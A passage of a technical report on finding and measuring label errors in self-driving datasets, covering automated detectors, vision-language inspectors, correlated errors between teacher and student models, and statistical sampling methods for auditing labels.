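The trained detector is far better than the earlier method at finding planted errors, but the two have about the same precision on real errors, where reviewers would have to examine 15 flags to find one. The detector does better on planted errors partly because the same software made the errors used to train and test it. The earlier method also could not find labels for nonexistent objects, which made up a third of the planted errors.

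Even the 70% is probably too high. The researchers collected their 459 real errors by reviewing flags from the earlier method and their own. Errors that neither method flagged are missing from this list, so they do not lower either method's recall. The researchers themselves note that the list is only a selection.

In another test, they removed the camera image from the detector's input, and it found 96.3% of the planted errors, compared with 95.8% with the image. This suggests that it worked mainly by judging which differences between the labels and the other model's prediction looked like errors. It therefore has no difference to judge when the other model misses the same motorcycle as the labeller.

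### Vision-language models as inspectors

*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz, 2025) replaces the person who reviews flags with a VLM, which can examine the image itself. The system first compares a conventional detector's boxes with the labels and flags every conflict. It then crops the image around each disputed box, draws the box on the crop and prompts the VLM to check whether the box contains, for example, a pedestrian and whether it fits well enough.

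The researchers planted 758 errors in a tenth of KITTI, so that about 30% of the labels in that tenth were wrong. The table shows how many of the planted errors each VLM recognised, as a share of those the detector passed on.

| VLM | Badly placed box | Wrong class | Missing label | Label for no object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
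| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1% | 57% | 99% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 with additional training | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

Without additional training, the VLMs had the most trouble with badly placed boxes. The researchers suggest this was because the models had no information about how much error the dataset's rules allow. Training on only 2,000 boxes, half of them with planted errors and descriptions of what was wrong, largely solved this for Llama, a relatively small model. Newer VLMs may need less additional training.

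The complete system with the trained Llama found 92% of the planted errors, and 94% of its flags were correct. But this precision depends on the unusually high number of errors. The system wrongly flagged 46 correct labels, or about 2.6% of them. Applied to 1,000 labels, the same rates give:

| Wrong labels among 1,000 | Found | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 276 | 18 | 94% |
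| 30 | 28 | 25 | 52% |

When the researchers ran the system on the original KITTI labels, with no planted errors, it flagged 71 labels. They inspected these themselves and judged 39 to be wrong, a precision of 55%. Most were labels for objects completely hidden behind something else.

Nobody searched the unflagged labels for errors, so the system's recall on real errors is unknown. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled all of KITTI and counted 3,614 errors among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high, or about 360 in a tenth of the images, although Vasa and colleagues describe the dataset as fairly clean. The two groups used different rules, and AutoVDC excluded heavily hidden objects, so 39 out of 360 is not a recall figure. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the system missed many real errors.

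In a second experiment, the researchers trained the detector that supplies the conflicts on another driving dataset, nuImages, after errors had been planted in 15% of the labels. Only 19% of the conflicts it reported were real errors. The trained VLM rejected most of the false ones, which raised precision to 78%. But it could not catch the 14% of errors that the detector had missed, because it checks only the conflicts the detector reports.

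Vasa and colleagues say that AutoVDC does not address systematic errors, because a detector trained on consistently wrong labels tends to reproduce them, so the system finds no conflict. They also suggest that some of the correct labels the system flags are rare, difficult cases. A developer who deletes flagged labels automatically would then remove examples that the student model needs.

### Meta's automated verifiers

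Meta used automated checks on a much larger scale to produce the training data for SAM 3. In the process that Carion and colleagues describe, SAM 3 proposes masks for a phrase such as "striped cat". One check tests whether each mask is good and fits the phrase. Another tests whether the accepted masks cover every striped cat in the image. If any are missing, a person corrects the labels.

At first, people did both checks. Meta then used their decisions to train two versions of Llama 3.2 to take over. The researchers tested these verifiers against the majority vote of several people, and tested a person the same way after leaving out that person's vote. The mask verifier matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for people. The completeness verifier matched it 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for people. If the verifier and most of the people overlooked the same object,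 these figures would not show the error.

The verifiers roughly doubled the speed of labelling. In a test on food and drink, which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on, the time per combination of image and phrase fell from 50 seconds to 23. Most of the saving came from phrases for objects that were not in the image, which took people 6 seconds instead of 30. When the object was present, the time fell from 207 seconds to 152. Phrases for absent objects made up 88.5% of Meta's data, so a developer labelling busy streets, where most images contain cars and pedestrians, might see a smaller speedup.

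These verifiers are also the two additional models that closed almost half the gap between SAM 3 and people on Meta's benchmark. Of the 8.3 points gained, 7.2 came from using the completeness verifier to judge whether the object was there at all, and 1.1 came from removing bad masks.

The mask verifier was usually as good as people on new kinds of images, even without new examples. The completeness verifier usually did worse than people until Meta gave it a few thousand human decisions from the new domain. This is plausible, since the missing objects in a new domain may look unfamiliar. A developer who moves a labelling system to a new city or a new type of robot should therefore have people check for missing objects first.

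Verified labels were still useful for training. When half the training data came from Meta's best existing labels, SAM 3 improved almost as much on food and drink with labels that only the verifiers had checked as with labels that people had also corrected. Unverified labels were much less useful. Without Meta's existing labels, the gap between verified and human-corrected labels was wider, which the researchers attribute mainly to missing objects.

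### Why flags do not give an error rate

A team cannot use the flags it has reviewed, even thousands of them, to estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole dataset, as the KITTI pedestrian labels show. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues searched KITTI images that had 896 pedestrian labels in the original dataset. Each share in the table is the number of errors divided by the sum of errors and original labels, which is how they calculated it.

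| Who or what found the errors | Errors | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 186 | 17% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 260 | 22% |
| People searching every image | 330 | 27% |

The labels are the same in all three rows, but they look cleanest to the team with the weakest detector. The number of flags can also fall without the labels getting better. If the team retrains its detector on the current labels, the detector may learn to reproduce their mistakes and stop flagging them.

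The share of flags that turn out to be correct is also a poor estimate of the label error rate. In the Lyft scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real omissions, but this figure doesn't measure the share of all objects that had no label, because Fixy put the most suspicious candidates first.

Comparing two checks gives a valid estimate of the total number of errors only if the checks miss errors independently. Suppose one check finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second check found half of the errors on the first list, so its 50 errors may be half of the total, which would then be 100. In practice, a small, half-hidden pedestrian is hard for both checks, so the lists overlap more than they would if the misses were independent, and the estimate is too low.

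A reliable estimate of label errors requires a random sample, because it has to include places that no check flagged. For their 2026 benchmark, Penquitt and colleagues had experts search 600 randomly chosen KITTI images for every visible object. The new labels still missed 11.6% of these objects, despite several rounds of human work.

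## Can a shared model hide its own errors?

When one model labels both the training data and the test data, its mistakes can disappear from the student's test results. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real objects and the labeller misses 50 of them. A student trained on the same model's labels misses the same 50 and 20 more. The test counts only the 950 labelled objects, and the student finds 930 of them:

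- measured recall = 930 / 950 ≈ 97.9%
- true recall = 930 / 1,000 = 93.0%

A better student can even get a worse result. Suppose another student finds the 50 unlabelled objects and misses only the other 20. The test has no boxes for those 50, so it counts them as false alarms. If neither student reports anything that isn't there, the results are:

| | Student that shares the labeller's misses | Student that does not |
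|---|---|---|
| True recall | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Measured recall | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| Measured precision | 100% | 94.9% |

A developer who relied on the measured figures would choose the student that misses 70 objects over the one that misses 20. In a real example, Grounding DINO overtook the detectors trained on KITTI only when Penquitt and colleagues tested the models on more complete labels.

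The test overstates recall only because the labeller and the student tend to miss the same objects. If the student's 70 misses were unrelated to the labeller's, only three or four would fall among the 50 unlabelled objects and about 66 among the 950 labelled ones, so measured recall would match the true figure of 93%.

### Why a second model helps less than expected

An obvious remedy is to check the labels with another model. Suppose each model misses 5% of all objects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or two or three objects in 1,000. But an object that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. The correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both models miss exactly the same objects. For two models that each miss a share p:

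- share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both models miss an object is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6%. That is about 26 objects in 1,000, roughly ten times as many as if their errors were independent. The second model finds only about 24 of the 50 objects that the first one missed, rather than 47 or 48.

Shared errors remain a problem even with better models. If the labeller and the student each miss 1% of objects, they will both miss the same object once in 10,000 objects if their misses are independent, but about 50 times if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. In the example with 1,000 objects, that correlation is about 0.84.

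*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses a simplified version of this formula to study how much testing a self-driving car needs. Under the paper's most favourable assumptions, showing directly that the car's perception is safe enough takes about 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Using two redundant systems with a correlation of only 0.01 would reduce this to 15 billion, which is still too many to label. According to the paper, such low correlations are rare, and proving one takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

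### How similar are the errors of different models?

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over 187,544 human-labelled objects in nuScenes and reported how many objects both missed. The other two columns are calculated from their figures with a version of the formula that allows for unequal error rates.

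| Distance | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Part of the overall correlation of 0.40 arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But even for nearby objects, the detectors shared almost twice as many misses as we would expect if their errors were independent. They both missed 46% of bicycles, compared with 23% of cars. These rates are high partly because a badly placed box counted as a miss.

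Detectors given the same image are even less likely to fail independently. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested several on images from a driving simulator, which records exactly where every object is. A single detector had an error rate of 19.4%, counting both misses and false alarms. That detector and one of a different design shared errors on 9.6% of objects, and all five detectors in a larger group shared errors on 4.4%. Five independent detectors with the first one's error rate would have shared errors on only about 0.03%.

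The number of shared errors also depended on which models were paired. Two versions of the YOLO detector shared errors on 15.6% of objects, while the best pair of unrelated designs shared errors on 7.1%.

Training models on different data may reduce shared errors more than giving them different designs. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation of their errors was 0.71, and using different designs barely changed it. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) and *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) also found that networks' mistakes differ more when they learn from different datasets. Gottschalk and colleagues could force their networks to disagree more, but at the most extreme setting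 average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

None of these experiments compared a teacher with its own student. A teacher and its student probably make more similar errors than two separately developed models do, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) describes this problem in a system that detects marine animals. The developers tried training students on machine labels, but decided the teacher was too unreliable and would pass on its systematic errors. They kept the original detector and improved the ranking of its detections instead.

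### What language models can and cannot tell us

The largest studies of shared errors concern language models, and the vision-language models that write and check labels build on the same technology. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

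*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

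A majority vote does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was correct 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. A labelling system that keeps only the boxes most of its models agree on can discard a correct detection in the same way. Sending every disputed box to a person avoids this but produces many false alarms.

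The general pattern probably carries over to perception, but the percentages do not. A multiple-choice question requires an answer and includes plausible wrong ones, whereas a detector that misses a motorcycle produces no output for it. The results apply best to tasks in which a VLM judges text, such as NVIDIA's use of GPT-5 to both write and assess explanations of driving decisions. For missing bounding boxes, the driving measurements are more informative.

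Stronger models can share fewer misses in total while their remaining misses become more alike. When Cao and colleagues substituted stronger detectors, the share of objects that both detectors missed fell. Goel and colleagues found an association between similarity and favourable judgments, but did not prove that one causes the other.

### One model in several roles

In December 2025, Waymo said that a single model, the Waymo Foundation Model, underlies three parts of its development system. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates virtual traffic for training and testing, and the Critic reviews drives and flags poor behaviour. When the Critic flags an event, Waymo generates a better response and trains the Driver on it. The Simulator then tests the new Driver, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.

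Waymo acknowledged the risk in August 2026, when it wrote that without a robust Critic the Driver could end up "grading its own homework". If the shared foundation model fails to recognise wheelchair users at night, the Driver might pass one too closely, and the Critic might fail to flag the error because it does not recognise the person either.

A shared model could hide its own errors, but this failure has not been documented. Waymo does not say whether its automatic labellers also come from the foundation model, and it gives no figures for how often the Driver and the Critic make the same mistake.

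NVIDIA offers other developers a similar arrangement with Alpamayo 2 Super, which it presents as a model that can serve as a teacher, an evaluation critic and a "data engine" that produces labels. NVIDIA argues that using separate models for these jobs makes it harder to compare their outputs and investigate errors. Using one model does make both easier, but a developer who used it in all three roles would train a student on the model's labels and then have the same model grade the student.

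### Which safeguards are independent of the labels?

Waymo adapts the foundation model separately to each role, which produces three large teachers and three sets of smaller students. The Critic's training may teach it to notice things the Driver ignores. But all three teachers start from the same model, so adapting them separately is weak protection against something the foundation model never learned to recognise.

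Waymo's cars also have a separate validation layer, an AI-based system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. It can stop the car from steering into a pedestrian that the software has detected. Whether it helps with an undetected pedestrian depends on its inputs. Waymo's 2025 account links this validation to the foundation model's own representation of objects, so the check would not cover a person missing from that representation. The layer would offer much better protection if it also examined the raw sensor data, but Waymo does not specify whether it does.

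Cameras, lidar and radar are physically independent, but Waymo feeds all three into one network, so an omission in the network's training labels could affect how it interprets data from all of them. The sensors can also fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that calibration errors can misalign the sensors' data while every sensor appears healthy. Several sensors are still better than one. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo promotes also suit its commercial position.

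Maps are another source of information, but they show roads and kerbs, not the pedestrian who has just stepped off one.

Simulation has an advantage over recorded data because the simulator keeps a list of every object it places in the scene. If it places a wheelchair user and the Driver fails to react, the test can count the miss without a labeller. However, someone must first think to include wheelchair users. A simulator based on the same foundation model as the Driver may also draw them in a way that makes them unusually easy for the Driver to recognise.

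Human judgment is independent only if people look at the recordings directly. Waymo combines its measurements with expert judgment before deployment. If those experts review only measurements and events that the Critic selected, they may never see the scene with the missed wheelchair user. When a judge model scores the outputs, as in NVIDIA's test of Alpamayo's labels, Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers.

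Real-world driving depends less on labels than any other safeguard, because a collision happens whether or not the software detected the other person. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and in December 2025 it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the system as a whole, but the software could still be failing to detect some kinds of people whom the cars meet too rarely to affect the overall results.

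Even 200 million miles of driving is not enough to show that an automated car causes no more deaths than human drivers. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that human drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million kilometres for each death they cause. By their method, an automated car would have to drive about three times that distance (about 470 million miles) without causing a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Changes to the software during that time complicate the result.

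### References that do not share the error

The most direct solution is a gold set, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared these mistakes using error consistency, which equals the correlation above when both make the same number of errors. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency was 0.71 between two image networks, 0.33 on average between two people, and only 0.07 between a person and a network.

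The gap may have narrowed since then. *LAION-C* (2025) reports correlations between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and newer vision models on a different set of distorted images. If a person and a model each missed 5% of objects, they would both miss the same 1.0% to 2.4% of objects at these correlations. But people in the 2020 experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Experts who label a gold set can zoom in and replay the recording, so they should miss fewer of the objects that a model misses.

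Developers can measure the shared errors directly by using the gold set to calculate the student's recall separately for objects the machine labelled and objects it missed. In the example with 1,000 objects, these figures are 97.9% and 0%, but they would be roughly equal if the errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which developers compare the disagreements between a student and its teachers with the student's actual errors on a moderate amount of correctly labelled data.

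A different sensor can extend this check to recordings that nobody has labelled by hand. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector had missed, and 72% of those within 10 metres. The camera detector found 22% of the lidar detector's misses and was particularly useful for small objects such as traffic cones. The reference detector must not have learned from the labels under test. On a test track, developers can avoid detectors by putting a satellite receiver on a dummy pedestrian and recording its position.

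Later frames can provide a reference even when the same model examines them, because the picture changes. With the camera from the earlier example, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 28 pixels high at 60 metres and 113 pixels high at 15 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers those 45 metres in a little over three seconds. If the model recognises the pedestrian at 15 metres, the developer can trace them back through the recording and add the missing labels. The test then counts the student's failure to detect the pedestrian at 60 metres.

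Comparing images taken a fraction of a second apart can sometimes reveal a detector's errors. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) shows a detector's results for two nearly identical images taken 0.03 seconds apart. The detector found three of the four people in each image but missed a different person each time, so comparing the results could reveal the misses.

Moving objects are harder to trace back. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in three seconds, so the software needs lidar points or intermediate images to find the earlier position. If the model fails to recognise wheelchair users at every distance, the developer needs a person or a separately developed detector to find them.

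## How many labels must people audit?

Auditors who want to count missing boxes have to search randomly chosen scenes, because a sample of existing boxes cannot include the missing ones. The number of scenes they need depends mainly on how rare the errors are and how similar the scenes are to each other.

### Scenes instead of boxes

In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) also prefer to sample whole images rather than single boxes, because the usual statistical formulas assume independent draws. Two boxes in one image are not independent, since they share the same light and the same dirt on the lens.

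The team can sample single frames, clips of a few seconds, or regions such as everything within 30 metres of the vehicle. It also has to decide whether to count omitted objects or scenes with at least one omission. If a labeller omits 1% of objects at random and every scene contains ten objects, 9.6% of scenes have at least one omission. The calculations below mostly count scenes, because each scene is then either right or wrong.

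Frames from the same drive are rarely independent. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly copies, and a labeller that misses a pedestrian in one frame usually misses the same pedestrian in the next. The correlation ρ measures how alike the errors within a drive are. If a team inspects n frames, with m frames from each drive, they are worth about as much as this number of independent frames:

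- n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between frames from the same drive is 0.5, 100 frames from each of ten drives provide as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20, independent frames. If the correlation is 0.1, they provide as much as about 92. One frame from each of a thousand unrelated drives would provide a full thousand independent frames.

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured this effect in Japanese television news. A face recognition system and people had both labelled whether the prime minister was on screen in 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts. The correlation of the machine's errors within a broadcast was 0.50. In simulated audits, 95% confidence intervals that treated all frames as independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of runs. When people labelled 5% of the frames, the typical error was nearly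 twice as large if those frames made up whole broadcasts as if they were spread over all broadcasts.

Driving data may be more or less correlated than television news, so a team has to measure ρ in its own recordings. Spreading the sample also takes auditors more time, because they have to get used to each new scene. A team might therefore inspect two or three moments from each drive, several minutes apart.

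Objects in the same image can be correlated too. Penquitt and colleagues report that their new KITTI labels missed 11.6% of objects, with a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, which is consistent with treating the roughly 6,000 objects in the 600 images as independent. If misses in the same image had a correlation of 0.2, with ten objects per image, the margin would be about 1.3 points.

### From a count to an interval

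Suppose auditors search 300 independent scenes and find omissions in six. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but another sample of 300 might contain three such scenes or ten. A confidence interval gives the range of error rates that fit the result. The exact 95% interval here runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. Its lower end is the rate at which six or more scenes with omissions would turn up in only 2.5% of samples, and its upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would.

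The simpler formula in many textbooks gives 0.4% to 3.6%, which makes the labels look better. Klie and colleagues advise against it because it performs poorly for rates close to zero, which is where a team hopes its error rate will be.

If the auditors find no errors at all, the upper limit follows from a short calculation. When a share p of all scenes is bad, the probability that n random scenes are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

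- upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If an audit of n random scenes finds no omissions, the omission rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that at most one scene in 1,000 has an omission therefore takes about 3,000 scenes with none. Showing a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenes, or 2,500 hours of work at five minutes per scene. If the audit finds one omission, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the team would need about 4,700 scenes to show a limit of one in 1,000.

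The size of the dataset hardly affects the precision of an audit, as long as the sample is a small part of the dataset. Three hundred random scenes from 100,000 give almost the same confidence interval as 300 from ten million. A fixed share, such as the 10 to 20% of human-written labels that NVIDIA's auditors examine for Alpamayo-R1, is therefore a poor guide to precision. The age of an audit matters more, because a new version of the labeller can make mistakes that don't appear in the old sample.

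### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A team that only has to decide whether to release a batch can often inspect less. For acceptance sampling, it chooses an error rate that it is willing to accept and a higher one that it wants to reject. It then looks for a sample size n and a maximum number of errors c that meet two conditions:

- a batch with the acceptable rate passes with a probability of at least 1 − α
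- a batch with the unacceptable rate passes with a probability of at most β

Klie and colleagues studied two settings. The stricter one has a batch of 1,000 items, an acceptable error rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 3%. It allows a 1% chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate (α) and a 10% chance of accepting one at the unacceptable rate (β). One suitable plan is to inspect 428 items and accept the batch if no more than eight are wrong.

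Inspectors can save more work by examining one item at a time and stopping as soon as the result is clear. With a cap on the number of inspections, this method needed up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. In a simulation on a text dataset in which 6.4% of sentences had a wrong label, inspectors would reject the dataset after checking 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 under a plan with a fixed sample size. The saving was smaller for a dataset with a 2.0% error rate, which lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. Inspectors would need 462 inspections on average instead of 682, and could either accept or reject the dataset.

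A plan that accepts a batch only if the audited sample contains no errors needs the smallest sample, but it also rejects many good batches. Suppose a team would be happy with omissions in 0.1% of a large batch's scenes, but wants at least a 95% chance of rejecting the batch if 1% of its scenes have omissions.

| Scenes inspected | Errors allowed | Batches with 1% errors rejected | Batches with 0.1% errors rejected |
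|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 95% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 95% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 95% | 3% |

Under the 299-scene plan, the team would send back a quarter of its good batches for relabelling, which could easily cost more than inspecting another 329 scenes. Allowing errors without enlarging the sample wouldn't solve this, because a team that inspected only 200 scenes and tolerated two errors would pass 68% of batches with a 1% error rate.

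It is easy to misread the 95%. It means that a batch with 1% errors has a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that only 5% of the batches that pass are bad, because that share also depends on how many bad batches the labeller produces. Take 1,000 batches under the 299-scene plan, each with either 1% or 0.1% errors:

| Bad batches produced | Bad batches that pass | Good batches that pass | Share of passed batches that are bad |
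|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 667 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 25 | 371 | 6% |
| 900 | 45 | 74 | 38% |

Klie and colleagues blur this distinction in one sentence, where they use β to describe a batch that has already passed, but their equations define β correctly.

The guarantee also covers only one attempt. If a team resamples rejected batches without repairing them, a batch with 1% errors has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts.

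### Rare people and dangerous places

Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a wheelchair user. A random sample of 3,000 scenes will include about three such scenes. Even if the labeller misses half of all wheelchair users, there is a one-in-eight chance that it labelled all three correctly, and the auditors would then find nothing wrong.

A better approach is to divide the recordings into groups, called strata, such as night, heavy rain, school zones, or junctions where the vehicle turns across a crossing. Each stratum needs its own sample, large enough to support a separate conclusion. If auditors checked 300 scenes in each of ten strata, 3,000 in total, and found no errors, they could put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate in every stratum.

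The team should define strata with information that does not come from the labels, such as the time, the weather record or the map. If it searches the machine labels for wheelchair users, it will find only the ones that the labeller recognised. If it instead samples data recorded near hospital entrances, where wheelchair users are more common, it can also find the ones that the labeller missed.

To estimate the rate for the whole dataset, the team has to give each stratum its proper weight. Suppose that a dataset has 95,000 scenes from the day and 5,000 from the night, and auditors inspect 500 of each:

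| | Scenes inspected | With an omission | Each inspected scene represents | Estimated bad scenes in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 5 | 190 | 950 |
| Night | 500 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

The estimated total is 1,350 bad scenes out of 100,000, or 1.35%. Dividing the 45 bad scenes by the 1,000 inspected would give 4.5%, which is too high because half of the inspected scenes were recorded at night.

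When sampled labels carry very different weights, a single error can noticeably change the overall estimate. In *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, raters audited a language model's judgments of whether search results were relevant. They sampled 90 of the 2,212 results judged irrelevant and 90 of the 32,526 judged relevant, so that the smaller group had enough cases. Each sampled result from the larger group therefore represents about 361 results, and one error there moves the estimate for the whole dataset by about 0.7 percentage points.

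Teams can also vary the chance of selection from scene to scene. Flags from disagreement checks cannot provide an error rate by themselves, but teams can use them to set these chances. For example, a team might inspect each flagged scene with a probability of 50% and every other scene with a probability of 1%. To estimate the error rate, the team then counts each error found in a flagged scene as 2 errors and each error found in an unflagged scene as 100. Every scene needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for scenes that could never be drawn.

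*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) provides valid confidence intervals for samples chosen with a model's help in this way. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the model improve as people label items and chooses each new item from all those that remain. On eight datasets, this usually made better use of human labels than an earlier method that considers items in a fixed order, but simple random sampling was sometimes more efficient.

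Rare omissions are difficult for such methods. Suppose auditors inspect 1,000 of 100,000 unflagged scenes and find no errors. A formula that uses the spread of the observed errors would imply that all the unflagged scenes were free of errors, but by the 3/n rule, up to 300 of them could still contain an omission.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses sampling to decide which labels experts should replace. Experts first label a random sample, from which the method estimates how many errors the model makes at each level of uncertainty. They then label every item whose uncertainty is above a threshold, set so that the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays below a limit with 95% probability. On ImageNet, a collection of photos, the model alone was wrong 22% of the time. With a limit of 5%, experts had to label about 40% of the images.

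This approach works well when every item has exactly one label. But in a driving scene, an object without a box has no uncertainty score, so it would never reach an expert. The error limit also applies only to the average, so all of the remaining errors could fall on motorcycles.

### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

Machine labels can also make an estimate more precise, even when some of them are wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the machine's answers for the whole dataset and use a small human sample to correct them:

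- estimate = machine average over all scenes + average of (human answer − machine answer) in the audited scenes

Suppose a team wants to know the average number of pedestrians per scene. The machine labels average 2.10 over 100,000 scenes. In 500 random scenes, auditors count 0.15 more pedestrians per scene than the machine did, so the corrected estimate is 2.25.

The precision depends mostly on how much the differences between people and machine vary. Busy and empty streets differ greatly, so pedestrian counts might have a standard deviation of 3, while the differences have one of only 0.6. The 95% margin would then be:

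- human counts alone: 1.96 × √(3² / 500) ≈ 0.26
- human and machine counts: 1.96 × √(0.6² / 500 + 3² / 100,000) ≈ 0.06

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the machine labeller is. The audited scenes must be representative of the rest and must not come from the labeller's training data, because it would probably do better on scenes it was trained on. The method also assumes that the auditors' answers are correct.

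In the television study, the face recognition system missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances, so the uncorrected machine labels put the prime minister's screen time 1.8 percentage points below the true 10.9%. The 95% intervals from these labels contained the true value in only about 20% of simulated runs. When people labelled up to 15% of the broadcasts in full, the combined method of Broska and Howes had about half the typical error of human labels alone.

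Prediction-powered inference helps less with estimating how many labels are wrong, because that number is the correction itself, which only people can supply. To need fewer human labels, the team must have a second prediction of which scenes contain errors, for example from a disagreement check. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the prediction and the truth. The following savings come from the paper's formula for yes-or-no answers, with invented values for the check.

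| Scenes with an omission | Share of these that the check flags | Share of other scenes that it flags | Human inspections saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 70% | 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 42% |

The same check saves much less work when omissions are rare, because most of its flags are then false alarms. A mediocre check therefore hardly reduces the auditing work for the rare errors that matter most for safety. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that with very few human labels, a common version of the combined method can be less accurate than using the human labels alone.

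### Estimating what nobody saw

All these calculations assume that auditors find every omission in the scenes they inspect, but people miss objects too. A team can estimate how many they miss by having two reviewers search the same scenes separately and using the same calculation as for two automated checks. If Anna finds 40 unlabelled objects, Ben finds 35 and 28 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. Together they found 47, so both missed about three.

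As with automated checks, the estimate is too low if the same objects are hard for both reviewers to find. Suppose there are really 60 unlabelled objects. Twenty are so obvious that both reviewers find them all. Of the other 40, which are small or dark, Anna finds 20 and Ben finds 15. If they find these independently, about eight will be on both lists. The reviewers again report 40 and 35 objects, with 28 in common, but now 13 objects are on neither list.

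Sorting objects by size, distance and lighting before comparing the lists reduces this problem. It does not help with objects that no reviewer could recognise from the recording, such as a pedestrian who is three pixels wide. For those, the team needs other information, such as a later frame or data from another sensor.

The calculation also requires that neither reviewer sees the other's work or the machine's labels, and many labelling processes don't meet this requirement. In *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, one expert corrects the machine's draft labels and another then audits the corrected version. This is a sensible way to repair labels, but both experts start from the machine's draft, so comparing their corrections gives no reliable estimate of what both missed. The paper acknowledges that such checks cannot eliminate systematic bias.

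In the relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues, people marked objects in three rounds and saw the marks from earlier rounds. If each round had independently missed 30% of the objects, less than 3% would have stayed unmarked. But when experts searched the finished labels, they found that 3.8% of objects were still missing in Cityscapes, 6.1% in COCO, 9.3% in VOC and 11.6% in KITTI. Some of these may have been marked and then lost in later steps, but small and crowded objects are probably hard for everyone to spot. These figures are minimums, since the experts could have overlooked some objects too.

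### What published audits look like

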